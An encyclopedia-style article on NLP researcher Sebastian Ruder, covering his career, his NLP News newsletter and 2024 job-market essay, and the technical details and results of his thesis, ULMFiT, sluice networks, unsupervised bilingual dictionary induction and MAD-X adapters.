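# Sebastian Ruder: career and research in natural language processing

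## Career, public writing and honours

Sebastian Ruder is a German researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the study and building of computer systems that handle human language. He works at Meta in Berlin, where he studies how well large language models perform in languages other than English and how to measure that performance. He previously worked at DeepMind, Google and the Toronto company Cohere. Most of his research addresses the practical problem that good language technology needs a great deal of data, while most tasks and languages have little.

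A language model is trained to predict text, such as the next word of a sentence, and a large one is called an LLM. Until the late 2010s, developers mostly built a separate system for each task using labelled data, which consists of examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as film reviews marked favourable or unfavourable. Labels are expensive, and pretraining reduces the need for them. In pretraining, a developer trains a model on a large, general body of text, taking the right answers from the text itself. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller amount of data for a particular task. This is one form of transfer learning, which uses what a model learned from one task, domain or language to improve its performance on another. Researchers compare the resulting models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with scoring rules.

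### Education and employment

At school Ruder liked both languages and mathematics and could not choose between them. He found a small bachelor's programme in computational linguistics at Heidelberg by luck, he said in Snorkel AI's *Measuring NLP Progress With Sebastian Ruder*, an interview from his DeepMind years. The programme taught formal theories of syntax and semantics, with programming on the side. He also studied at Trinity College Dublin. During his studies, according to his *About* page, he worked with Microsoft, SAP, IBM's Extreme Blue internship scheme and Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to contribute to open-source software. After his first degree he meant to join an NLP startup, but then he found a doctoral programme that combined a company job with a university place, and chose that instead.

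Ruder studied for his doctorate at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics at the National University of Ireland, Galway (now the University of Galway), and worked at AYLIEN, a Dublin startup that sold text analysis. In his thesis, *Neural Transfer Learning for Natural Language Processing*, Ruder (2019) names two supervisors, John Breslin of the university and Parsa Ghaffari, AYLIEN's founder. The University of Galway's *Dr. Sebastian Ruder* page lists Breslin as the primary supervisor. The Irish Research Council, AYLIEN and the Insight Centre funded the work, and Ivan Titov and Paul Buitelaar examined it. The title page is dated February 2019, while the university's record of *Neural transfer learning for natural language processing* is dated 7 June 2019. Presumably the first is the manuscript date and the second the publication date.

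He kept both affiliations to the end. TWIML's podcast episode *Milestones in Neural Natural Language Processing with Sebastian Ruder* (29 October 2018) introduces him as a PhD student and AYLIEN research scientist. A conference tutorial of 2 June 2019 still lists both affiliations, though conference papers go to press some weeks ahead, so he may already have been leaving by then.

He then joined DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. In 2021 he announced in his newsletter issue *Pre-training + Massive Multi-tasking, Benchmarking in NLP, EMNLP primer* that he had moved to Google Research that week. He planned to continue working on multilingual NLP and to focus on under-represented languages, which have little data or few tools regardless of how many people speak them, especially languages of Sub-Saharan Africa. In the same issue he urged readers with similar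 plans to apply to the Lacuna Fund, which funds datasets. The fund's call that year included mentoring with Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages.

His later biographies omit his 2021 move from DeepMind to Google Research. They list "Google DeepMind" as his only employer between Galway and Cohere, although Google did not create that organisation until April 2023, when it merged DeepMind with the Brain team of Google Research. By the time he left, the new name covered his first employer and a good part of his second, so the biographies probably use it for the whole period for brevity. A reader who relies on them alone would miss the change of laboratory, and with it when he announced the African focus.

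By February 2024 Ruder was at Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, where he led the multilingual team. The month in which he left for Meta is uncertain. He spoke at HiTZ, the Basque centre for language technology, on 6 February 2025, and the notice for the talk, *Multilingual LLM Evaluation in Practical Settings* (Ruder, 2025), describes him as a Meta research scientist in Berlin. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which first came out in October 2024, also gives his address as Meta, with a footnote that he did the work while at Cohere. The footnote shows that he was at Cohere before Meta, but the address doesn't establish that he had moved by October, because authors often change an address when they revise a preprint. In September 2025 Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, gave their affiliation as Meta Superintelligence Labs, the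 division Meta had set up that year for its AI work.

### The 2024 post on the AI job market

When Ruder joined Cohere, he published *Thoughts on the 2024 AI Job Market* in his newsletter, NLP News. The article describes how research jobs had changed and then explains why he chose the company.

Ruder's account starts around 2019, when he finished his PhD. Models were then too weak for most real uses, so researchers tested them on simplified datasets. Anyone who wanted to work on the hardest problems went to a university or one of a few big company laboratories. Turning a result into a product could take a team months or years, if it worked at all. Ruder makes one exception for machine translation, where new statistical methods and later neural ones improved the products people used.

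Pretraining narrowed that distance. Ruder's example is BERT, a pretrained language model that Google built into its search engine, producing one of the biggest quality gains in the product's history. Basic research questions, such as how to measure the quality of generated text or how to teach a model to reason, became relevant to products companies sell. Ruder argues that companies have a reason to keep a new method secret if they believe it gives them an edge over competitors, which makes publishing harder. He also sees an effect on what people choose to study, because researchers struggle to justify time on an unproven idea when most projects in their laboratory immediately improve a product.

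Ruder illustrates the growing secrecy with a sequence of model releases. Developers gave away early pretrained models such as ELMo, T5 and his own ULMFiT. They kept GPT-3 and PaLM behind programming interfaces but still described the architecture and data in their papers. The papers on GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini disclosed neither. Ruder's dblp bibliography entry, *Sebastian Ruder*, lists him as one of the PaLM 2 report's many authors.

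The claim about individual researchers is harder to assess. Ruder writes that the top industry laboratories, which had published papers steadily, were releasing very few about LLMs, but he gives no count. His own publication list is a poor test because it covers only one person. dblp records 13 of his preprints for 2023 and nine for 2024. Six of those nine present datasets or evaluations, which a company can publish without telling competitors how it trains its best models. The list therefore fits his argument reasonably well, even though he kept publishing.

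He also thought that research was becoming concentrated in very large projects. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, had more than 300 authors, GPT-4 more than 200 and Gemini more than 900. Such projects need engineers who can build large-scale systems and specialists in areas such as data, evaluation and safety. Teams of that size find it hard to set priorities and make decisions quickly. They also draw people away from other research, such as the search for alternatives to the Transformer, the network design used in current language models.

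A reader commented on the post that the concentration came mostly from unequal access to computing, and that it might ease as more providers rent out clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training. Cheaper access would help a small team start, and Ruder agreed that research had come to need more computing. But he attributed the size of the projects mainly to people and the range of skills they bring, which a rented cluster doesn't provide. He was also less pessimistic than the reader about researchers without a cluster. He wrote that universities still had plenty of directions that need little computing, and he wanted them to pursue the ones that companies would neglect.

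His advice to newcomers also changed. He used to tell them that a PhD was well worth the time. By 2024 he considered a startup a serious alternative for people who can work without much guidance and tolerate some chaos, because they would learn practical skills faster there, though the company's needs would determine what they worked on. He still preferred the PhD for people who want to follow their own curiosity, or to learn how to design experiments and develop taste in research problems.

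Several of his reasons for choosing Cohere follow from these complaints. The company kept its main commercial models proprietary but also ran a non-profit research arm, Cohere for AI, which published more than 30 papers in 2023 and organised Aya, a large volunteer effort to build multilingual training data and a model. Cohere already had the main parts of its LLM development in place but was still small enough for one person to take charge of an important part. Half the staff worked remotely, and many of the modelling staff were in Europe or on the American east coast, which suited Ruder because he was in Europe. He had also worked with some of his new colleagues at Google DeepMind.

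Another reason, which Ruder gives under the heading "Alignment", was that he wanted to work for a company whose goals he shared. Elsewhere in the post he uses the word in its usual AI sense of getting a model to behave as its developers or users intend. He judged companies by whether they put safeguards into their technology, what causes they supported and how they dealt with the wider community. Making models usable in more languages was a goal of his own that also served Cohere's customers.

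The post ends with a link to Cohere's job openings, so its praise for the company deserves somewhat less weight. But anyone can check its observations on secrecy by comparing the GPT-3 and GPT-4 papers.

### Blog, NLP-progress and newsletter

Ruder had been explaining the field on his blog since he was a student. He wrote long tutorials, including one on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, and one on multi-task learning, in which a single model trains on several tasks together. Another post reviewed the history of neural methods in NLP and grew out of a session at the 2018 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning meeting. He also picked ten ideas from that year's papers that he expected to see more of. When he submitted his thesis, he wrote a short guide to it titled *Neural Transfer Learning for Natural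 Language Processing (PhD thesis)*, in which he explained which parts were new and which had already appeared as papers.

He also taught in person, giving a tutorial with Matthew Peters, Swabha Swayamdipta and Thomas Wolf at a conference in Minneapolis in June 2019. The abstract, *Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing Tutorial* (Ruder, Peters and colleagues, 2019), opens with the weakness of training a separate model on a single dataset for every task, which takes many examples and works best on narrow problems.

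Ruder maintained NLP-progress, a public repository that listed the datasets for each NLP task and the best results on them. He told Snorkel AI that such a list helps people discover datasets and problems they had never heard of, such as classifying posts on dark-web forums. In the same interview, he credited general benchmarks with much of the recent progress, but said he was looking forward to finer measures than a single accuracy figure, especially in multilingual work, where researchers often cannot read the languages in which their models make mistakes.

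*NLP News* was the most regular of these projects. Ruder wanted something between the quick, anecdotal talk on Twitter, which was his main source, and the rigour of conference papers. Each issue picked out highlights from research and industry. In *About NLP News*, he presents it as help for people who cannot keep up with the number of new papers. He also mentions there that he invests in young AI startups, which is relevant to his writing about the industry. The front page of *NLP News* lists over 26,000 subscribers.

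Ruder's newsletter, *NLP News*, seems to have stopped. On 8 June 2026, the newest issue in its feed was an essay on evaluating LLMs, dated 13 May 2024. Nothing in that issue suggests that he planned to stop, and the newsletter's description of him still has him at Cohere. It had paused once before, for a couple of months in 2021 while he was changing jobs, and he then promised to continue at a more sustainable pace.

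### Collaborators

Ruder singles out two mentors, Barbara Plank and Anders Søgaard, in the acknowledgements of his thesis, and thanks his research colleagues at AYLIEN, John Glover, Chris Hokamp and Demian Gholipour. He also co-authored ULMFiT with Jeremy Howard of fast.ai.

Ruder had many more co-authors at DeepMind and Google. He wrote repeatedly with Jonas Pfeiffer and Ivan Vulić, who developed MAD-X with him, a method for adapting a model to new languages, and with Graham Neubig, a co-author of the XTREME benchmark. Jonathan Clark, Xinyi Wang and Clara Rivera were frequent co-authors at Google. Much of the work on under-represented languages came from larger groups that included speakers of those languages. He co-authored several African-language datasets with David Adelani and Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad, and Indonesian ones with Genta Winata, Alham Fikri Aji and Samuel Cahyawijaya,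 including NusaX, which covers ten local languages of Indonesia.

Judging by the papers, Kelly Marchisio was Ruder's closest collaborator at Cohere. He also regularly wrote papers with Sara Hooker, Marzieh Fadaee and Julia Kreutzer of Cohere's research arm. At Meta, he and Chenxi Whitehouse co-led the MENLO project.

Few of these collaborations began or ended when Ruder changed jobs. Søgaard, a mentor from the Galway years, wrote a paper with him and Vulić in 2022. Ahmet Üstün worked with him on multilingual transfer the same year, while Ruder was at Google, and later co-authored several of the Cohere papers. Whitehouse had already been one of Ruder's many co-authors on SEACrowd, a 2024 collection of resources for Southeast Asian languages.

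### Honours

Long author lists make prizes hard to attribute, and the Aya project is the case most likely to mislead. It produced two papers for the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference in the field. One presented the dataset and the other the model trained with it. The model paper won a best paper award. Ruder co-wrote the dataset paper with 32 others, but dblp does not list the model paper among his 2024 publications, so the award belongs to colleagues on the project rather than to him.

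His individual honours are more modest. The Irish Research Council, which chooses doctoral students by competition, supported his PhD. Later recognition came mostly through editing proceedings, a job organisers tend to give to people whose judgement they trust. He co-edited the proceedings of a large Asia-Pacific NLP conference in November 2022 and of a workshop in New Orleans the following month on transfer learning, the subject of his thesis. In 2023 he edited the proceedings of the Big Picture Workshop with Yanai Elazar, Allyson Ettinger, Nora Kassner and Noah Smith.

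## Transfer learning: the Galway thesis and ULMFiT

A developer who trains a separate model for each task starts each one from random weights. If the first model filters spam and the second sorts legal documents, the second uses nothing the first learned about English. Ruder objected in his thesis that nobody can label enough examples for every new task in each of the world's 6,000 or so languages. He also cited studies in which models trained this way failed on text unlike their training data.

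### Definition and taxonomy

Ruder adapts his definition of transfer learning from a 2010 survey by Sinno Pan and Qiang Yang. A domain is a pair $\{\mathcal{X}, P(X)\}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the space of possible inputs and $P(X)$ is a probability distribution over them. A task is a triple $\{\mathcal{Y}, P(Y), P(Y \mid X)\}$, where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible labels, $P(Y)$ is how common each label is overall, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of each label given an input. Ruder added $P(Y)$ to the survey's definition. A classifier learns $P(Y \mid X)$. In transfer learning, it learns the target version, $P_T(Y_T \mid X_T)$, using information from a source domain $D_S$ and a source task $T_S$, where the source differs from the target in domain ($D_S \neq D_T$) or task ($T_S \neq T_T$).

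The taxonomy first divides transfer learning by whether the task changes. Suppose the task is always to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Moving from book reviews to reviews of kitchen appliances is domain adaptation, because the inputs come from the same space but with different frequencies. If the model moves from English reviews to German ones, the input space changes, so this is cross-lingual learning.

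If the tasks differ, the type of transfer learning depends on the order in which the model learns them. In multi-task learning, the model learns them together, for example by learning to label parts of speech and find people's names during the same training run. In sequential transfer learning, it learns one after the other, for example by first learning to predict the next word of an article and then learning to classify reviews.

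Real cases often mix these types. Legal documents and social media posts have such different vocabularies that they could almost count as two languages. Ruder distinguishes such cases from cross-lingual ones by whether the features come in corresponding pairs, as English and German words roughly do.

### The thesis's claim and contributions

The thesis's main hypothesis is that neural networks that use relevant information from related domains, tasks and languages outperform networks that don't, across a wide range of NLP tasks. Ruder adds that transfer may help less when a task already has enough labelled examples or when no relevant source exists.

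NLP systems already used some transfer learning. Developers routinely started their models with pretrained word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, but these supply only a network's first layer. In his thesis abstract, Ruder calls this implicit transfer and argues that more explicit transfer is the key to coping with scarce training data.

He offers four groups of contributions in support, one for each branch of the taxonomy. For domain adaptation, he developed methods that select the most useful training examples for a new domain. For multi-task learning, he and his co-authors designed one architecture that learns what to share between tasks and another that relates the tasks' label sets. The cross-lingual work examines when researchers can build bilingual dictionaries without supervision. For sequential transfer, the thesis presents ULMFiT and compares ways of adapting pretrained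 models. In his guide to the thesis, Ruder lists the taxonomy and the reviews of domain adaptation and sequential transfer among the new parts.

### Sluice networks

The usual way to train a network on two tasks is hard parameter sharing, in which both tasks use the same hidden layers and only the output layers differ. This works well for closely related tasks. For others, a designer has to decide which layers to share. In *Latent Multi-task Architecture Learning*, Ruder, Bingel and colleagues (2017) count $5^{19}$ possible designs, about 19 trillion, for two three-layer networks. Their sluice network learns which layers to share during training.

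Each task has its own stack of three recurrent layers, which process a sentence word by word. Both stacks read the same word and character embeddings, so the tasks always share that first layer. Each recurrent layer has two halves, called subspaces. With two tasks, this makes four outputs at each level, and the network mixes them before passing them up:

$$\tilde{h}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{4} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

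Here $h_j$ is the output of one subspace and $\tilde{h}_i$ is the mixture that goes to the next layer. If the $\alpha$ weights that connect the two tasks are zero, the tasks share no information at that level. If all the weights are equal, the result is hard parameter sharing. A second set of weights, $\beta$, determines how much each of a task's three layers contributes to its final prediction, so a simple task can use an earlier layer than a complex one. A penalty term discourages the two halves of a layer from storing the same information.

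The network learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together with its other weights. With two tasks and three layers, it has only 48 $\alpha$ and six $\beta$ values, and training takes 5–7% longer than with hard sharing.

The sluice network's gains were small and depended on the task. The main experiment used chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases, with part-of-speech tagging as the helper task. Ruder and colleagues trained on one kind of English text, such as newswire or telephone conversations, and tested on six others. The sluice network averaged 86.15% accuracy, against 84.80% for a network trained on chunking alone, 84.97% for hard sharing and 85.67% for cross-stitch networks, the strongest rival. In recognising names in unfamiliar kinds of text, it performed about the same as single-task training (93.60% against 93.59%). When one sluice network was trained on four tasks at once, it was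 slightly worse at chunking than a network trained only on that task.

*A Brief Review of Deep Multi-task Learning and Auxiliary Task Learning* (2020) criticises sluice networks for sharing features with equal weights, so that unhelpful tasks count as much as useful ones. This is wrong about the features, because the network learns the $\alpha$ weights. When Ruder and colleagues gave the helper task random labels, its weight quickly dropped. The criticism applies better to the training procedure, which sampled the tasks equally regardless of usefulness.

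### How ULMFiT works

By 2018, computer vision researchers rarely trained models from scratch. They usually fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. KDnuggets' *More Effective Transfer Learning for NLP* (2018) reports that Ruder, in an essay that year, attributed NLP's lag to the lack of an established dataset and source task for learning general models.

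In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), Howard and Ruder proposed language modelling as that source task because it needs no labels and text is nearly unlimited. Earlier attempts to fine-tune language models had mostly produced disappointing results. Howard and Ruder blamed the training methods, which caused models to overfit small datasets and lose what they had learned in pretraining (catastrophic forgetting).

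ULMFiT has three stages. In the first, a developer pretrains a language model on WikiText-103, a set of 28,595 Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. The model is an AWD-LSTM, a recurrent network with three layers. Pretraining takes the most computation of the three stages, but it only has to happen once.

Next, the developer fine-tunes the language model on text from the target task. If that text is film reviews, the model is still trained to predict the next word, but now in reviews, whose vocabulary and style differ from Wikipedia's. This stage also needs no labels.

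Finally, the developer adds two layers that output a class, such as favourable or unfavourable, and trains the classifier on labelled reviews. Only the added layers start from random values. Because a few words anywhere in a long review may decide its class, these layers receive the network's state after the last word, along with the maximum and average of its states as far back in the text as memory allows.

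Three techniques protect the pretrained knowledge. The first, discriminative fine-tuning, gives each layer its own learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. If $\theta^l$ stands for the weights of layer $l$, $\eta^l$ for its learning rate and $J$ for the error that training reduces, the update at step $t$ is

$$\theta^l_t = \theta^l_{t-1} - \eta^l \, \nabla_{\theta^l} J(\theta), \qquad \eta^{l-1} = \frac{\eta^l}{2.6}$$

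If the top layer's learning rate is 0.01, the next layer down gets $0.01/2.6 \approx 0.0038$ and the one below it about 0.0015. Lower layers hold more general knowledge of the language, so they should change less.

Slanted triangular learning rates vary the rate over time, in both the second and the third stage. The rate rises quickly, so that the model soon reaches a suitable region, and then falls slowly while the model refines its weights. For $N$ training steps, of which the first $c = 0.1N$ (rounded down) are the rise,

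$$p = \begin{cases} t/c & \text{if } t < c \\ 1 - \dfrac{t-c}{9c} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \eta_t = \eta_{\max} \cdot \frac{1 + 31p}{32}$$

The constants 9 and 31 come from Howard and Ruder's usual settings, in which the learning rate rises for the first tenth of training and its lowest value is 1/32 of its highest. In a run of 1,000 steps with a maximum of 0.01, the rate starts at about 0.0003, peaks at step 100, falls to about 0.005 by step 550 and ends at about 0.0003.

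Gradual unfreezing is used only when training the classifier. Training starts with the last layer while the others stay fixed. After one pass through the data, the next layer down is unfrozen too, and so on until the whole network is training. By the time the lower layers start to change, the new layers, which began with random weights, have already learned reasonable ones.

### Results and ablations

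Howard and Ruder tested ULMFiT on six datasets, using the same architecture and nearly the same settings throughout. They trained one model that read forwards and another that read backwards, and averaged their predictions. The table gives the percentage of test examples each system got wrong.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Best earlier error | ULMFiT error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Film reviews, 2 classes | 25,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
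| TREC-6 | Question types, 6 classes | 5,500 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| AG | News topics, 4 classes | 120,000 | 6.57 | 5.01 |
| DBpedia | Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 560,000 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Yelp-bi | Business reviews, 2 classes | 560,000 | 2.64 | 2.16 |
| Yelp-full | Business reviews, 5 classes | 650,000 | 30.58 | 29.98 |

The earlier systems included CoVe, a transfer method that takes its features from a machine translation model, and convolutional networks built for text classification. CoVe had an error rate of 8.2% on IMDb, nearly twice that of ULMFiT.

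The abstract somewhat overstates these results, reporting error reductions of 18–24% "on the majority of datasets" when the table shows reductions of that size on three of the six (IMDb, AG and Yelp-bi). Howard and Ruder acknowledge that the improvement on TREC-6 was not statistically significant, because the test set has only 500 questions. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reports somewhat worse figures from rerunning the published code on IMDb, but still treats ULMFiT as the strongest baseline for that dataset.

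Howard and Ruder removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. They used only forward models and measured errors on a held-out tenth of the training data. Wikipedia pretraining cut the error on the small TREC-6 dataset from 10.67% to 5.69%. On AG, which has more than 20 times as many labelled examples, it reduced the error only from 5.52% to 5.38%, as one would expect from the thesis's first caveat.

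The second stage also helped. Without it, the IMDb error was 6.99%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the language model reduced this to 5.86%, adding discriminative rates reduced it to 5.55%, and adding the slanted schedule reduced it to 5.00%. On TREC-6, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly worse than skipping the stage.

The evidence for the classifier-stage techniques is more mixed. Training only the last layer, the standard approach in vision, gave a 16.09% error on TREC-6, worse than training from scratch (13.36%). On TREC-6 and AG, gradual unfreezing alone did no better than training all layers at once. Combined with the slanted schedule, it did much better, with errors of 5.04% on IMDb and 6.02% on TREC-6. Adding discriminative learning rates lowered these to 5.00% and 5.69%, differences of only one review in 2,500 and about two questions in 550.

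The low-data test is the most direct evidence for the thesis's central claim. In the supervised version, ULMFiT used only 100 labelled examples from the target task and no other text from it. It matched a model trained from scratch on 10 times as many labelled examples for IMDb and 20 times as many for AG. In the semi-supervised version, the second stage also used 50,000 unlabelled examples for IMDb and 100,000 for AG. With the same 100 labels, ULMFiT then matched a model trained from scratch on 100 times as much labelled data for IMDb and 50 times as much for AG. The abstract gives the 100-fold figure without mentioning the unlabelled reviews used to reach it.

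### The collaboration and the question of priority

Howard told the story of ULMFiT about five years later in *The End of Finetuning*, an interview on the Latent Space podcast. He and Rachel Thomas had founded fast.ai to make deep learning usable by people without large computers, and its first lesson included transfer learning. He reasoned that a model would have to learn a lot about the world to finish sentences from Wikipedia, and that fine-tuning could put that knowledge to use. His friends in NLP told him it definitely wouldn't work. When he finally tried it, he had a record result on IMDb within hours.

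Howard tells most of this in the first person singular, which fits the division of labour in the paper. According to a footnote, he and Ruder contributed equally, with Howard focusing on developing and implementing the algorithm and Ruder on the experiments and writing.

Howard and Ruder weren't the first to fine-tune a language model. Their paper credits Andrew Dai and Quoc Le with proposing this in 2015, although Dai and Le needed millions of documents from the target domain and reached a 7.64% error on IMDb. Weng is therefore too generous in *Generalized Language Models* in saying that ULMFiT was the first to explore combining a pretrained language model with fine-tuning for a task. Posting on Hacker News as jph00, Howard claims more narrowly that Dai and Le came earlier but missed the importance of first pretraining on a large general corpus. He also counts ULMFiT among the first LLMs.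 DataFunTalk's *The Origin of Large Language Models* describes a public argument about which model was the first LLM. The answer depends largely on how big and how general a model has to be to count as one.

### ELMo, GPT and BERT

*Transfer Learning for NLP I*, a seminar chapter, groups ULMFiT with ELMo and the first GPT as the "first wave" of transfer learning in the field. All three start with a language model pretrained on unlabelled text. ELMo provides word representations to a separate model for each task, whereas with ULMFiT and GPT the language model itself is fine-tuned. BERT is also fine-tuned as a whole, but it was pretrained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

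GPT and BERT replaced ULMFiT's LSTM with the Transformer. An LSTM processes a passage one word at a time, while a Transformer can process all the words of a training passage in parallel and connect distant ones directly, which made much larger models practical. The podcast's hosts put ULMFiT at about 24 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while the larger version of BERT had 340 million. GPT also used a collection of books instead of Wikipedia for pretraining.

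The evidence that ULMFiT directly influenced GPT is suggestive but mostly comes from Howard. ULMFiT appeared as a preprint in January 2018, about five months before GPT, so it was early enough to have influenced it. Howard says that Alec Radford, GPT's lead author, cited CoVe, ELMo and ULMFiT as inspirations. Of these, only ULMFiT fine-tuned the full language model. In *ULMFiT vs GPT*, a thread on fast.ai's own forum, someone replied with a screenshot from the GPT paper and wrote that ULMFiT "paved the way" for pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Weng's endorsement adds some support because she worked at OpenAI, which developed GPT. This evidence does not establish that Radford's team would have built GPT differently without ULMFiT.

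### What remains of the recipe

By June 2019 these methods were common enough for Ruder to teach them at the Minneapolis tutorial with Matthew Peters, who had led the work on ELMo, and two others. In their slides, *Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (Ruder, Peters and colleagues, 2019), they joked that they wanted to make the recent work "uncool again", meaning as accessible as possible. They showed the audience how to build a 50-million-parameter Transformer and pretrain it on the Wikipedia corpus used for ULMFiT. The pretraining took 15 hours on eight GPUs. They also warned that the tutorial mostly covered work on English.

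In his follow-up post, *The State of Transfer Learning in NLP*, Ruder noted that Transformers also start training with a rising learning rate, called warm-up, but that nobody had yet studied gradual unfreezing for them in detail. He no longer treated fine-tuning as the best choice everywhere. When the pretraining and target tasks were very different, it seemed better to leave the pretrained weights unchanged and use the model's outputs as features. Large models fine-tuned on small datasets could also work very well in one run and fail completely in the next.

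Howard sees more continuity. In a Hacker News exchange, he says that GPT-3.5 Instruct, the basis of the first ChatGPT, used ULMFiT's three steps. Today's LLMs still learn from general text first and more specialised data later, but the last step is quite different. ULMFiT ends with a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas a chat model still generates text, and developers usually finish its training with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. For many classification tasks, users now describe the labels to an LLM in a prompt instead of training a model.

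Howard has also turned against training in separate stages. He told Latent Space that it causes models to forget, and that developers should instead include every kind of data they care about from the start, then gradually shift the mixture towards better and more specific material without dropping anything. The hosts gave Code Llama as an example. Meta had made it by training its Llama 2 model further on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code. The result was much better at programming but worse at general tasks that Llama 2 had handled well.

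## Transfer across languages: work at DeepMind and Google

ULMFiT needs at least a few labelled examples, and for most tasks these exist only in English and a handful of other languages. Cross-lingual transfer uses labels in one language to do a task in another. Suppose a developer wants to classify whether one Swahili sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, but has labelled pairs only in English. The developer can take a model pretrained on text in many languages, fine-tune it on the English pairs and run it on the Swahili ones. This is called zero-shot transfer because the model is trained on no labelled Swahili. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) tested it in *XTREME* with mBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The model classified 80.8% of the English pairs correctly but only 49.7% of the Swahili ones, where guessing would get about a third right.

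The developer could also translate the Swahili text and pass it to an English model, or pay Swahili speakers to label training examples. Hu and colleagues compared these options on question answering, where a system has to find the answer in a given passage. They used F1, which here measures how much the system's answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. With English labels only, mBERT scored 57.5 on Swahili. An English model working on translated text scored 73.3, and mBERT trained on the full Swahili training set scored 75.0. The comparison is rough, because the English model was larger and a few test questions dropped out in translation. With only 1,000 Swahili examples, mBERT scored 55.4, slightly worse than with English labels alone. Zero-shot transfer therefore makes most sense for languages that have neither a good translation system nor many labels.

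### Matching words without a dictionary

Ruder's doctoral work on the problem dealt with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, typically 300. These numbers mark a point in a space where words used in similar contexts lie close together. Alexis Conneau and colleagues had found a way to match the English and Spanish spaces without a dictionary or any translated text. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić examined when this method works.

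The method learns a matrix $W$ that moves English word vectors into the Spanish space. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the moved English vectors from real Spanish ones, while training adjusts $W$ to make that harder. Once the two clouds of points roughly overlap, the nearest Spanish word to each moved English word is a guess at its translation. The method keeps pairs of frequent words that are each other's best match and uses them as a small dictionary to refit $W$:

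$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert WX - Y \rVert_F = UV^\top, \qquad U\Sigma V^\top = \mathrm{SVD}(YX^\top)$$

The columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the vectors of the paired words. $W$ may only rotate or reflect the space, so the distances between English words stay the same. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factorising a matrix, gives the best such $W$ directly. The improved $W$ yields a better dictionary, which can be used to repeat the step.

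All of this assumes that the two spaces have nearly the same shape. If the words for dog, cat and horse form one arrangement in English and quite another in Finnish, no rotation will line them up. Søgaard and colleagues tested the assumption by drawing graphs that link each word to its nearest neighbours. Even for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations, the links differed. This is a strict test, since one different link is enough to fail it, so they also devised a graded measure:

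$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\lambda_{1i} - \lambda_{2i})^2$$

The $\lambda$ values are the largest eigenvalues of each graph's Laplacian matrix, and they summarise how the graph is connected. The sum includes enough of them to make up 90% of the total of all the eigenvalues. A higher $\Delta$ means the graphs are less similar.

The table gives the percentage of test words whose nearest word in the other language was a correct translation. For the middle column, Søgaard and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a starting dictionary of words spelled identically in both languages, such as names.

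| Language pair | No dictionary | Identical words | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 | 2.56 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 | 3.27 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 | 3.14 |
| English–Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 | 5.01 |
| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 | 7.33 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 | 6.61 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 | 3.98 |

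The score for Finnish remained zero even with a larger corpus of 1.7 billion words. Even the Spanish score fell to almost zero when the English and Spanish text came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, or when different algorithms produced the two sets of vectors. The method was therefore weakest for languages with little text, where it would have been most useful, because people working on them can rarely choose a corpus to match the English one.

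The shape of the languages probably doesn't fully explain the failures. In about one run in ten, Estonian, Finnish and Greek did as well as Turkish, and using vectors with only 40 dimensions raised accuracy for all three to between 13% and 25%. Unstable training must account for some of the failures. The correlation between $\Delta$ and accuracy was strong (0.89), but it was based on only eight language pairs. There is better evidence for the practical advice to use a little supervision, even from identically spelled words, which gave better results in seven of the eight cases.

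### MAD-X

By 2020 researchers could use a single model pretrained on about 100 languages instead of matching the separate word spaces of different languages. Such a model must fit all its languages into the same parameters, so it does worse on languages with little text and worse still on those missing from its pretraining. In *MAD-X*, Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020) proposed leaving the model's original parameters unchanged and inserting small trainable modules, called adapters, into each layer. Ruder, then at DeepMind, was the senior author.

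A language adapter computes

$$\mathrm{LA}(h, r) = U\,\mathrm{ReLU}(D h) + r$$

where $h$ is the layer's state and $r$ its output before normalisation. In the main experiments, $D$ compresses 768 numbers to 384, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and $U$ expands the result to 768 again. Because the formula adds $r$ back, the adapter only has to learn a correction. Task adapters have the same design but compress to 48 numbers.

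Suppose the task is to find names in Quechua, but the labels are in English. The developer first trains an English and a Quechua language adapter, each on unlabelled Wikipedia text, by having the model fill in hidden words. Next, the developer inserts the English adapter, stacks a task adapter on top and trains only the task adapter on the labelled English sentences. To run the system on Quechua, the developer replaces the English adapter with the Quechua one and keeps the task adapter. Twenty languages and five tasks would need 25 sets of adapters, whereas fine-tuning a whole model for every combination would need 100 models.

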